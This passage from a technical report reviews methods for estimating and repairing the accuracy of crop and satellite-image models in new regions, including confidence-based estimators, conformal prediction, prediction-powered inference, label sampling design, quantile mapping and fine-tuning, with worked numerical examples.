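| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.665 | 0.559 | 0.106 |
| Thizy, France | 0.533 | 0.532 | 0.001 |

Kearney has the highest estimate of the six, although the model was more accurate at three of the others.

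These are changes of season, and they use labels from the same site. For a change of region, the source can be Kearney, Urbana and Wichita Falls in season, where accuracy averaged 0.764 and confidence 0.761. For three foreign sites, also in season, the formula then predicts an accuracy of 0.59 at Thizy (the true figure was 0.56), 0.75 at Santa Maria (0.69) and 0.62 at Giurgiu (0.43). The estimates for Thizy and Santa Maria are tolerable, but the one for Giurgiu is 0.19 too high, and a user most needed a warning there because accuracy was lowest.

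Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on 12 classifiers of everyday photographs. Under natural shifts, estimates that assumed no change in accuracy were off by 23 percentage points on average. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and the DoC formula reduced it to 7.2. The error fell to 5.0 with a version of DoC that was also fitted to artificially damaged images, to estimate how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. Estimates based on several standard measures of distance between datasets were no better than average confidence.

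They also tried a set of photographs chosen to fool a classifier, on which accuracy fell by 87 points. DoC's estimate was off by 39 points when it had learned from damaged images, and still off by 29 when it had learned from natural shifts. The formula can't handle confident errors, whether they come from hand-picked photographs or from bare fields in Illinois.

### Counting the confident predictions

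Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimated accuracy by counting confident predictions instead of averaging confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target examples above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy.

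Suppose a model classifies ten source fields with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45, and gets seven right. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold that seven of the ten confidences exceed, such as 0.70. In the target region the confidences are 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40. Four are above 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 40%. Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy. The average fell from 0.786 to 0.687, about 10 percentage points, so DoC estimates 60%.

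Some fields above the threshold will be classified wrongly and some below it correctly. The threshold is chosen so that these two groups are equal in number on the source data, where they cancel out in the accuracy estimate. ATC is accurate in the target region if the groups are still about equal there, even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated. At Kearney, the off-season model confidently and wrongly labelled much of the scene "other", so the groups were very probably no longer equal.

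The satellite results come from FMoW-WILDS, the dataset of land and building uses, and look much better than the crop results. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points, as measured by Garg and colleagues and later by Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Agreement-on-the-Line*.

| Estimate | Garg and colleagues | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 2.9 |
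| How often two similar networks agree | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Agreement on the line | – | 1.3 |

The two columns come from different sets of models, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The target images come from later years, but every world region supplied some training images, so neither column includes a test on a new region. Garg and colleagues averaged over 12 target sets, six for each of two periods, so a 15-point error on one set would add only 1.25 points to the average and could go unnoticed. The obvious place to look for such an error is Africa, where a standard network lost 37 points of accuracy.

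Their test with unfamiliar kinds of object is a closer parallel to a new region. The models were trained on some kinds of object within each broad category and tested on others, much as a crop model might be applied to maize varieties absent from its training data. With entropy as its score, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points across four such datasets, compared with 4 to 10 when the kinds of object were familiar. The other methods had larger errors.

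### The same images, two different answers

Garg and colleagues also proved that labelled source data and unlabelled target data don't determine accuracy in the target region without a further assumption that fixes P(y|x) there. Knowing that the shift is either covariate or label shift is not enough; the user has to know which.

The wheat and maize example from the start of this report shows why. A certain pattern of reflected light appears in 10% of maize fields and 30% of wheat fields. The source region has 80 maize fields and 20 wheat fields. The model calls every field maize, so it is right 80% of the time there. In the target region, the user sees the pattern in 26% of fields.

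If this is covariate shift, fields with the pattern are still maize 57% of the time and the rest 84% of the time, so accuracy is 0.26 × 0.57 + 0.74 × 0.84, or about 77%. If it is label shift, the pattern still appears in 10% of maize fields and 30% of wheat fields, so the region must be 20% maize for the pattern to appear in 26% of all fields. Accuracy is then 20%. The images are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which assumption is correct.

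*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift. The first calculation relies on this assumption and overstates accuracy by 57 points if the shift is label shift.

### When models agree with each other

Across many models, accuracy in a new setting often lies on a straight line when plotted against accuracy in the old one, but fitting that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues found a way round this for neural networks. They measured agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same class, which needs no labels. On the same transformed scale as before,

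Φ⁻¹(target agreement) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

and where accuracy follows a line, a and b turn out to be nearly the same for agreement as for accuracy. The user fits the line to pairs of networks, then reads off the target accuracy of each network from its source accuracy.

On FMoW-WILDS, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. The standard network in *WILDS* was 59.7% accurate in the training years. The agreement line predicts 54.5% accuracy for the later years, and the measured accuracy was 53.0%. These figures combine all regions, so a developer would have to fit the line to African images alone to have a chance of detecting the drop in accuracy there.

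Users can also check whether the agreement points lie on a line, and shouldn't trust the estimate if they don't. The points were scattered on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital and on photographs from new wildlife cameras, and the method's average error was about 5 percentage points. ATC's error was about 12 percentage points on both.

The check can't detect concept shift, though. If the target region has the same mix of images but different correct answers, every pair of networks agrees as often as before. The points then lie exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 0, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy. The check also misses errors caused by shortcuts that the networks share, such as the circular fields.

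Matching lines appeared only for neural networks, so the method isn't suited to the random forests common in ecology. It also needs several models, and the more accurate of its two versions needs at least three. Saved copies from different stages of one training run can stand in for separate models, but on one set of everyday photographs this raised the average error from 1.1 to 2.2 points.

### Asking only whether accuracy fell

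Someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know whether its accuracy has fallen too far, rather than its exact value. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin the user chooses. It uses confidence, entropy and similar signals to predict whether each of the model's answers is right, with a small logistic regression trained on labelled source data. It then compares the average prediction in the source and the target. The test assumes the model is worse than allowed until the data show otherwise, so a small or ambiguous sample produces "inconclusive" instead of approval. On FMoW-WILDS, it detected drops of more than 3% with 100% accuracy.

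Detecting a fall in accuracy is easier than measuring it, as the Prithvi sites show. A user who replaced the filter's correctness estimate with plain confidence and set a margin of five points would have withheld approval at Urbana, Kearney and Santa Maria, even though the accuracy estimates there were far too high. The same rule would have rightly approved Thizy, but wrongly approved Wichita Falls, where accuracy fell 13 points, and Giurgiu, where it fell 24. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure their correctness estimates are calibrated in the target region without assumptions about how it differs from the source.

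Other recent methods add information that average confidence leaves out. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) points out that a model can be confident while predicting only a few classes, and scores its predictions by their nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of probabilities. If a model labels 100 pixels fallow with complete certainty, the norm is 10. If it is equally certain but divides the pixels evenly among four classes, the norm is 20. This measure did better than confidence alone under shift, and it might have detected the excess of "other" labels at Kearney. But a correct map would also score low where one crop dominates the region, as wheat does in the Indian dataset.

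*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's performance by using optimal transport to compare its outputs with the label mix of the training data. Most of the estimate's errors stayed below 0.1, and it was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels. For crops, this approach has a similar problem, because the training mix is a poor reference wherever farmers grow a different mix of crops.

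*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, which makes it possible to estimate F1 as well as accuracy. That would suit maps of minor crops, provided the model is about as overconfident for each class in the target region as in the data used for the adjustment. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first one's accuracy from a description of the shift, but it needs labelled datasets for training and another labelled dataset to adapt to each new model.

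### Coverage and risk

Withholding predictions can make part of a map usable when the whole map is not. Coverage is the share of predictions the user keeps, and risk is the share of kept predictions that fail. The user ranks the predictions by a score, removes the lowest first, and plots risk against coverage. With a good score, risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks, whereas removing predictions at random leaves risk unchanged.

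Suppose a model's predictions for ten fields, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong and wrong. Keeping all ten gives a risk of 0.5, while keeping the top five leaves one error, a risk of 0.2. The average risk over all ten possible cut-offs, which approximates the area under the curve, is 0.27. Removing fields at random would give 0.5 on average.

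No ranking can rescue a model that is wrong nearly everywhere. If accuracy is a and the user keeps a larger share c, then

risk ≥ 1 − a / c

because there aren't enough right answers to fill the map. At Urbana off season, where a was 0.102, even a perfect ranking would leave a risk of 0.80 at half coverage. At Kearney it would leave 0.28. A user therefore needs some idea of overall accuracy before choosing how much to withhold.

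Lehmann and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks errors when satellite images deteriorate. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as cloud, noise or blur increased. This was partly because the largest possible gain falls with accuracy. Removing 10% of predictions can add at most 9 points at an accuracy of 0.84, but less than 2 at 0.15, the average under the heaviest cloud. The ranking also got worse. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the area above that of a perfect ranking, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under cloud of severity 3.

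### What disagreement in an ensemble can reveal

With an ensemble, the ranking can also use total entropy or either of its two parts, average entropy and mutual information. An example with two models that classify crops as maize or alfalfa shows what each part can detect.

| Probability of maize, model 1 and model 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
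| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the top row, both models are confident and they disagree. In the middle row, neither model can tell the crops apart. Total entropy is the same in both rows, but mutual information, one of its two parts, is high in the top row and zero in the middle one. More training data from similar places might settle the disagreement, but the uncertainty in the middle row may remain if the crops look alike in the images.

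In the bottom row, both models confidently predict maize, so every uncertainty measure is low. The measures would be just as low if the field grew alfalfa and both models were wrong.

### Withholding maps of fires, floods and landslides

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues designed SHRUG-FM to combine ensemble uncertainty with signs that an image is unfamiliar. It accepts or withholds whole images, using three kinds of signal:

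- The input signals describe the place, including its elevation, slope and land cover, as percentiles of the places in the encoder's pretraining data. They also include how densely that data covers the area.
- The embedding signals compare the image's embedding with 64 clusters of pretraining embeddings. One measures its distance from the nearest cluster, and another how much closer it is to that cluster than to the rest.
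- The task signals are the average entropy and mutual information of an ensemble, averaged over the area that the model maps as burned, flooded or hit by a landslide.

A decision tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions uses these measures to decide whether to withhold a prediction. In one example for burn scars, the tree withholds predictions for images whose embeddings fit no cluster well, and for any remaining images with high mutual information. An analyst can see from the tree why it rejected an image.

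The researchers counted an image as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6 for burn scars and floods, or below 0.5 for the harder landslide task. When no predictions were withheld, the failure rates were 0.33 for burn scars, 0.21 for floods and 0.53 for landslides. The table compares SHRUG-FM with mutual information alone.

| Task | Score | Risk at 75% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Area under curve |
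|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | SHRUG-FM | 0.223 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Burn scars | Mutual information | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.240 |
| Floods | SHRUG-FM | 0.149 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| Floods | Mutual information | 0.139 | 0.108 | 0.159 |
| Landslides | SHRUG-FM | 0.471 | 0.425 | 0.392 |
| Landslides | Mutual information | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.491 |

SHRUG-FM has the smaller area on every task, but its clearest gain at a fixed coverage is for burn scars at 50%. Its failure rate there was 0.090, compared with 0.137 for mutual information, the best single signal. That is about 12 failures instead of 18 among the 131 images kept from the test set of 263. Mutual information alone did slightly better for floods at 75% coverage and landslides at 50%. The landslide test has only 68 images, so half coverage leaves 34, and the difference of 0.013 is less than half an image.

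The researchers' own comparisons also cast doubt on the need for all three kinds of signal. Leaving out the input signals improved results on every task, reducing the area under the curve for burn scars, for instance, from 0.160 to 0.130. A tree that used only ensemble uncertainty also beat the full version on burn scars and floods. For landslides, adding the embedding signals seemed to help. The researchers suspect that the input signals add noise when training data are scarce, but keep them because analysts can interpret them.

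The larger difficulty in a new region is that the tree learns from labelled failures. Someone must already have mapped enough fires to show where the model succeeds and fails, and the tree's cut-offs must still hold in the target region. The burn-scar images all come from the United States, so the best result doesn't show whether a tree fitted there would work on fires in Portugal or Australia. A user without local labels might do better to rank images by mutual information, which needs no such training, and have an analyst check the most uncertain ones.

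### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Unlike the other methods, conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds however poor the model is. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer.

To get 90%, the user takes, say, 99 labelled examples the model was not trained on and scores each by one minus the probability the model gave to the correct class. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. If it is 0.70, the set for a new field includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. When the model is uncertain about a field, the set may contain three crops, and the user can treat the prediction as withheld.

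The guarantee requires the new field to be exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that all orders of the 100 fields are equally likely. The new field's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets will then be large.

Fields from a new region are not exchangeable with fields from the source region. In the earlier invented example of circular fields, the model gives maize 0.90 and alfalfa at most 0.10, so with the threshold above, the set contains only maize. Maize is the correct crop for 90% of circular fields in the source region and 30% in the target region, but the difference can't be detected from the size of the set.

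Weighting can repair part of this. Each labelled source example gets the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

so that types of field common in the target region count for more when the user sets the threshold. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct. Garg and colleagues state the same conditions for estimating accuracy by weighting: P(y|x) must be unchanged, and every kind of input in the target region must also occur in the source. Under label shift, the weights have to compare the frequencies of the classes instead.

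Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 90 of 100 labelled fields are irrigated and 10 are dry, while the target region has the opposite mix. Each dry field gets a weight of 9 and each irrigated field a weight of 0.11. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 100 labels carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. If the source had no dry fields at all, weighting could not make up for their absence. And if dry fields give a different harvest or grow a different crop in the target region, the weighted threshold will be wrong even with unlimited source labels. A random sample of labelled fields from the target region avoids all three problems, because those fields are exchangeable with the rest of the map.

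## Collecting local labels to measure and repair a model

With a few hundred labelled fields from the target region, the user can measure how often the model is right there, which is impossible with unlabelled imagery alone. The user should do this before putting any of the labels into retraining, because the model may need no repair, and without a measurement nobody can tell whether a repair worked.

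### How many labels a measurement needs

The labels should come from a probability sample of the region. In the simplest kind, the user picks random points on a map and sends a surveyor to each one. (Random points land in large fields more often than in small ones, so they measure accuracy per hectare. To measure accuracy per field, the user has to draw from a list of fields.)

If the model is right at a share p of n independently chosen points, the 95% margin of error is

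E = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the number of labels needed for a chosen margin is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so a user who can't estimate the accuracy should assume that value. A margin of ±5 points then requires 385 labels, and ±10 points requires 97. If accuracy is near 80%, 246 labels give ±5 points. The size of the region hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

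These numbers assume independent labels, but surveyors usually label many fields in each village they visit. Because neighbouring fields resemble each other, a model that is wrong about one of them is more likely to be wrong about the others. The design effect measures the cost:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the model being right on one field and being right on another in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of labels by D gives the equivalent number of independent labels. The table assumes ρ = 0.1 and an accuracy near 50%.

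| Labels | Layout | Design effect | Worth | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Independent | 1.0 | 400 | ±4.9 |
| 400 | 100 clusters of 4 | 1.3 | 308 | ±5.6 |
| 400 | 20 clusters of 20 | 2.9 | 138 | ±8.3 |
| 2,000 | 20 clusters of 100 | 10.9 | 183 | ±7.2 |

Labelling five times as many fields in the same 20 villages narrows the margin of error by only about one percentage point. At this correlation, labels from 20 villages can never give more information than 200 independent labels, so the money is better spent on visiting more villages. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a small pilot survey can give a rough local estimate.

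Rare crops need a different sampling design. If sesame covers 2% of a region, 400 random labels will include about eight sesame fields, too few to estimate reliably what share of sesame fields the model finds. The user can divide the region into strata using the model's map and sample the area mapped as sesame more heavily.

Suppose the map shows sesame on 5% of the land. The user places 100 labels there and 300 elsewhere, and surveyors find sesame at 60 of the 100 and 3 of the 300. Weighting each stratum by its area gives a sesame share of 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 63 in 400, or 16%. The model finds 0.030 / 0.0395, or 76%, of the sesame. This figure is uncertain because it depends on the three fields the map missed. If surveyors had found six, it would be 61%.

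### Combining a few labels with the model's map

A ministry may care less about accuracy than about a total, such as the share of land under maize. The map covers everything but may be biased, while the labels are right but few. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both:

estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − ŷ_j)

The first sum runs over all N places on the map, with ŷ = 1 where the map shows maize and 0 elsewhere. The second sum runs over the n labelled places, where y is what the surveyor found. This second sum measures the map's average error, which the formula then removes.

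For example, suppose the map shows maize on 40% of the land. At 400 random points, it wrongly shows maize 48 times and misses it 8 times. The correction is (8 − 48)/400, or −10 points, so the estimate is 30%. The margin of error depends on how much y − ŷ varies, and here it is ±3.5 points. The 400 labels alone would give about ±4.5 points, and matching ±3.5 without the map would take nearly 250 more labels.

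*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula is identical to one survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, so the method works even where a model has failed without warning, and the user doesn't need to know whether the shift is covariate, label or concept shift.

A bad map does cost precision. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that with a poor model the variance approaches that of the labels alone. With a yes-or-no map it can be worse than that. If the map in the example had wrongly shown maize 100 times and missed it 60 times, the correction would again be −10 points, but the margin would be ±6.1. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by scaling the map's contribution:

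estimate = ȳ + λ × (average ŷ on the whole map − average ŷ at the labelled places)

where ȳ is the average of the labels. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula and setting it to 0 ignores the map. The user chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on 1,596 labelled parcels of the Amazon. Detecting forest loss took 21 labels with a satellite map and 35 without it. The map alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true loss. In *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024), Lu, Kluger and colleagues applied the method to relationships between variables, such as forest cover and elevation in the United States. In their best case, adding the map helped as much as having 17 times as many labels. They recommend that anyone who publishes a map also publish a random set of reference labels for such corrections.

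The same formula can estimate accuracy if y is 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong, and ŷ is the model's confidence. On the in-season map of Giurgiu, confidence averaged 0.62, and a random sample of labels would have lowered the accuracy estimate by about 0.19, to about 0.43.

The guarantee depends on how the surveyors chose the places. If they kept to fields near roads, the average error they measured may not hold elsewhere. When the user knows each place's chance of selection, dividing its error by that chance corrects for the uneven sampling. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses a survey-weighted correction of this kind. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, studies what happens when the correction does not use those chances and the map's errors are spatially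 correlated. Statistical adjustment can then leave a bias that the reported margin of error doesn't include. Weights that give the right average can still give the wrong relation between the mapped quantity and elevation.

Comparing parts of a region requires a separate correction for each part. Suppose a region has two halves of equal size, and the map overstates maize by 15 points in the north and 5 in the south. A pooled correction of 10 points fixes the regional total but leaves the difference between north and south wrong by 10 points. Mozer derives the same result for treatment groups in experiments, and shows that collecting more labels doesn't reduce the bias.

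The basic formula also assumes that the model never trained on these labels. Anyone who plans to retrain the model should first set some of the labels aside for measurement, keeping all labels from the same village together.

### Correcting the inputs

The easiest repairs change the model's inputs without changing the model. One is to match image dates to the local growing season. Another is quantile mapping, which climate scientists have long used to correct simulations.

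*RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models that sharpen rainfall maps from a resolution of about 25 km to about 10 km. It used 18 regions, each covering 20 degrees of latitude and 20 of longitude. The models were trained on data from 2001 to 2020 in one, three, six or all twelve of the regions with good observations. They were then tested on data from 2021 and 2022 in the other six regions, which are mostly in the Global South. One model, a ResNet, predicted a single map, while two generative models, a GAN and a diffusion model, produced several possible maps.

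The score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), compares the whole forecast distribution with the rainfall y that satellites recorded:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability of at most z millimetres, and 1(z ≥ y) is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a single predicted value the score is just the absolute error.

Harder and colleagues conclude that the region affects performance more than the architecture does. This is partly because errors are larger where it rains more, so it is fairer to compare how much each model improves on simple interpolation of the coarse map. I calculated this from the published scores for models trained on all twelve regions. The GAN's improvement ranges from 32% in West Africa to 50% on the Tibetan Plateau, while the three models' improvements within a single region differ by 1 to 11 percentage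 points. The conclusion still holds, though the Tibetan Plateau accounts for much of the spread across regions.

Quantile mapping works like this:

1. Collect past rainfall inputs from the training region and the target region.
2. For a new input x in the target region, find the share of past values there that were no higher, F_target(x).
3. Find the value with the same rank in the training region, F_train⁻¹(F_target(x)), and give that to the model.
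4. Convert the model's output back to the target region's scale.

If 6 mm is the 90th percentile in the target region and 2 mm is the 90th percentile in the training region, the model receives 2 mm in place of 6 mm. The procedure requires no labels or retraining. The table shows the error in millimetres per hour, before and after mapping, for models trained only on western North America.

| Test region | Average rainfall | Diffusion model | GAN | ResNet |
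|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.10 | 0.091 → 0.092 | 0.075 → 0.093 | 0.083 → 0.093 |
| Amazon Basin | 0.18 | 0.182 → 0.182 | 0.179 → 0.179 | 0.187 → 0.181 |
| West Africa | 0.08 | 0.084 → 0.077 | 0.093 → 0.080 | 0.308 → 0.079 |
| Horn of Africa | 0.05 | 0.054 → 0.054 | 0.055 → 0.055 | 0.057 → 0.055 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.02 | 0.028 → 0.024 | 0.027 → 0.024 | 18,114 → 0.025 |
| Melanesia | 0.31 | 0.295 → 0.310 | 0.326 → 0.310 | 0.389 → 0.310 |

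The error fell in ten of the 18 cases, stayed the same in four and rose in four. Three of the four increases were at Cape Horn, where rainfall was already distributed much as in the training region, so there was little to correct. The very large ResNet error on the Tibetan Plateau was a numerical breakdown, and mapping prevented it.

In the rainfall column, all three models' errors after mapping are close to each region's average rainfall, which is the error you would get by always forecasting no rain. Mapping clearly removed the largest errors, but these scores don't show that the mapped models forecast rain much better than a constant zero.

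Quantile mapping addresses covariate shift in the scale of an input, and assumes that an input's rank matters more than its amount. That is often false for crops. If typical seasonal rainfall is 300 mm in a dry country and 800 mm in the source region, a yield model will receive 800 mm as the rainfall for the dry country's maize after mapping.

### Adapting the model without local labels

The next most demanding option is to adjust the model itself using unlabelled data from the target region. The test-time training method in MMEarth-Bench, the set of environmental tasks from Gordon and colleagues, does this while the model is in use. The developer first trains an encoder with two decoders. One predicts the quantity of interest, such as soil acidity, and the other reconstructs 12 kinds of data available everywhere, including elevation, land cover, temperature and rainfall.

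In the target region, the program takes eight places at a time and checks how well the second decoder reconstructs their data. It then adjusts the encoder in at most five small steps to reduce the reconstruction error, makes its prediction, and resets the encoder before the next eight. Each step changes the encoder's parameters θ by

θ ← θ − (η / M) Σ g_m / ‖g_m‖

where g_m is the gradient of the reconstruction error for data type m, M is the number of types and η sets the size of the step. Dividing each gradient by its length stops any one data type from dominating.

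Gordon and colleagues trained on data from outside Africa and tested on Africa. They compared the unadapted model with two adapted versions, one using random groups of places and the other using groups of neighbours. For each of eight encoders, the unadapted model had an average rank between 2.7 and 3.0, where 3 is last. Adaptation therefore helped consistently, but ranks don't show by how much, and the researchers still describe geographic generalisation as poor. The method can only help with covariate shift, because the 12 reconstructions contain no information about how African soils differ from others that look the same.

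Other methods use unlabelled target data during training. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*. It penalises features that would let a classifier tell the training region from the target region. They mapped maize, soybeans and "other" in five areas, each about 185 by 170 km, four in the United States and one in Serbia. Between two similar American areas, the method raised one network's accuracy from 84.9% to 91.2%, but the best network without adaptation reached 92.1%. In Serbia, the method improved accuracy on the two crops but lowered overall accuracy, because accuracy on "other" fell sharply.

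More pretraining on unlabelled data may not improve a model's accuracy in new regions. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting Presto, a small foundation model, for WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping service. An extra round of pretraining on WorldCereal's own images changed the macro-F1 for crop types in held-out countries from 0.650 to 0.645.

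### Retraining the last layer

If only the mix of crops has changed, the user needs no retraining, just the new class shares. Under pure label shift, the corrected probability of class k is proportional to

p_k × P_target(k) / P_source(k)

In the first section's example, a field with a certain pattern of reflected light had a 57% probability of being maize. The source region was 80% maize and the target region 20%, so the user multiplies the probability of maize by 0.25 and that of wheat by 4. After the user rescales the two results to add up to one, the probability of maize is 8%, which matches the 2 maize fields among the 26 with that pattern. The user can estimate the shares of the common crops from a random sample of a few hundred labels.

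If the relation between embeddings and crops has also changed, the user can train a new last layer on local labels and keep the encoder frozen. This can repair concept shift if the embedding still contains the information needed to tell the crops apart. A linear layer that assigns one of eight crops from AlphaEarth's 64 numbers has only 520 parameters, so it needs far fewer labels than an encoder with 600 million and trains in seconds on an ordinary computer.

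In the Corn Belt study, models using frozen AlphaEarth embeddings predicted western maize yields far better when their training data included the west, though some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising counties.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so it can also repair an embedding that lacks information needed in the new region. It can address any kind of shift that local labels reveal, but it needs the most labels. Butsko and colleagues report that fine-tuned encoders consistently do better than frozen ones.

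In the WorldCereal results, Presto's macro-F1 for crop types was 0.809 on a random split and 0.650 in countries that supplied no training labels. The same network without pretraining scored 0.782 and 0.620, so pretraining raised both scores without closing the gap. Local labels may recover some of Presto's 16-point drop, but not all of it, because the random split probably also benefited from neighbouring fields.

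Butsko and colleagues recommend adding local labels in steps to find out how many a task needs, though they don't report a curve of model performance against number of labels. To draw one, the user fixes a test set, fine-tunes the model on, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, repeats each size with several random draws of villages, and stops collecting labels when the curve flattens.

Long and colleagues plotted such a curve for models trained from scratch in one American area, using 500, 1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 400,000 labels. Accuracy rose and became more stable with more labels, but the gains levelled off beyond 10,000. Adding radar data and vegetation indices to a random forest's inputs helped more than using the next larger sample size, so extra inputs can also help a user who is short of labels. MMEarth-Bench tested models with different amounts of training data from outside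 Africa. With 5% of the training set, which is fewer than 280 places, no model achieved a positive R² for soil organic carbon.

### Where the figure of 3,000 labels per class comes from

Kolluru and colleagues, citing Long and colleagues, write that correcting a crop model for a new region typically takes about 3,000 labels per class from that region. Taken literally, that figure means a map with Prithvi's 13 classes would need 39,000 local labels, more than 20 times as many as the Senegal project had in its best year.

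Long and colleagues estimate that a model trained from scratch needs 3,000 labels per class to exceed 90% accuracy with three classes in one area of the American Corn Belt. They did not test that number directly. The closest sample size they tested was 10,000 labels in total, or about 3,300 per class, and the next smaller size was 1,000 in total, so the threshold could be well below 3,000 per class. They also say that it varies with the region and its crops.

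The labels were also unusually clean and cheap. They came from the official American crop map, and for maize and soybeans the researchers kept only pixels planted in a consistent pattern over eight years. A field survey elsewhere would cost much more and produce messier labels.

Their evidence on fine-tuning comes from Serbia. A model trained in the American Midwest classified 74.8% of Serbian test pixels correctly before fine-tuning and 76.1% after fine-tuning with 4,000 local labels, a quarter of which were used only to decide when to stop training. A random forest trained from scratch on 9,000 local labels reached 85.5%. The 4,000 labels therefore added 1.3 points, about the margin of error of a single score on their 4,000 test pixels, even assuming those pixels were independent. This is a small gain for that many labels, but it comes from one model in one region, and the 30-metre images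 were too coarse for Serbia's small fields.

### How a repair goes wrong

The Serbian random forest also shows the danger of testing a repair on neighbours of its training points. It had the highest test score of the three, but its map was fragmented and badly underestimated the area of cropland. The 13,000 Serbian labels came from about 2,000 fields, an average of 6.5 pixels per field. If the researchers split the pixels at random, most test pixels would share a field with a training pixel, and the model could score well by recognising the field. Assigning whole fields, or preferably whole villages, to either training or testing avoids this.

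Fine-tuning on an unbalanced sample can also make the model miss rare classes. Most Serbian labels were "other", and ordinary fine-tuning soon overfitted to that class and missed soybeans. Giving rare classes more weight made the model misclassify too much "other" land as maize or soybeans. Fine-tuning on an equal number of labels from each class worked best, although it meant discarding many labels.

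A repaired model may get worse in its source region, and under concept shift this can be unavoidable. In the earlier example of circular fields, no model can give the right probability of maize in both regions unless some input distinguishes them. It is safest to keep the original model for the source region and use the repaired copy only in the target. A developer who needs one model for both regions can mix source labels into the fine-tuning data, add an input that accounts for the difference between them, and test in both afterwards.

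Fine-tuning can damage the embedding even where the right answers agree. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described the mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Training often starts with a new, random last layer, and the encoder changes to compensate for that layer's early mistakes. This mainly changes the embeddings of inputs like the fine-tuning examples. Other inputs keep roughly their old embeddings, which no longer suit the last layer. Accuracy then improves on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones it can fall below what retraining only the last layer would have given. Their remedy was to train the last layer first, then the whole network. Gordon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on other continents may similarly erase some of what the encoders had learned from unlabelled African images.

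The new labels may also be wrong. According to *On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping* (2024), labels from ground surveys and farmers' declarations are close to 100% accurate, but some regions have only labels that another model produced. If there are two classes, and the model and the labels are each right on 90% of fields with independent errors, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of fields. The model's measured accuracy is then 8 points too low. If someone made the labels by reading the same satellite images, their errors may match the model's, which would make the measured accuracy too high. Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't correct either bias. Having a second surveyor label a random tenth of the fields, without seeing the first labels, gives a rough estimate of the error rate.

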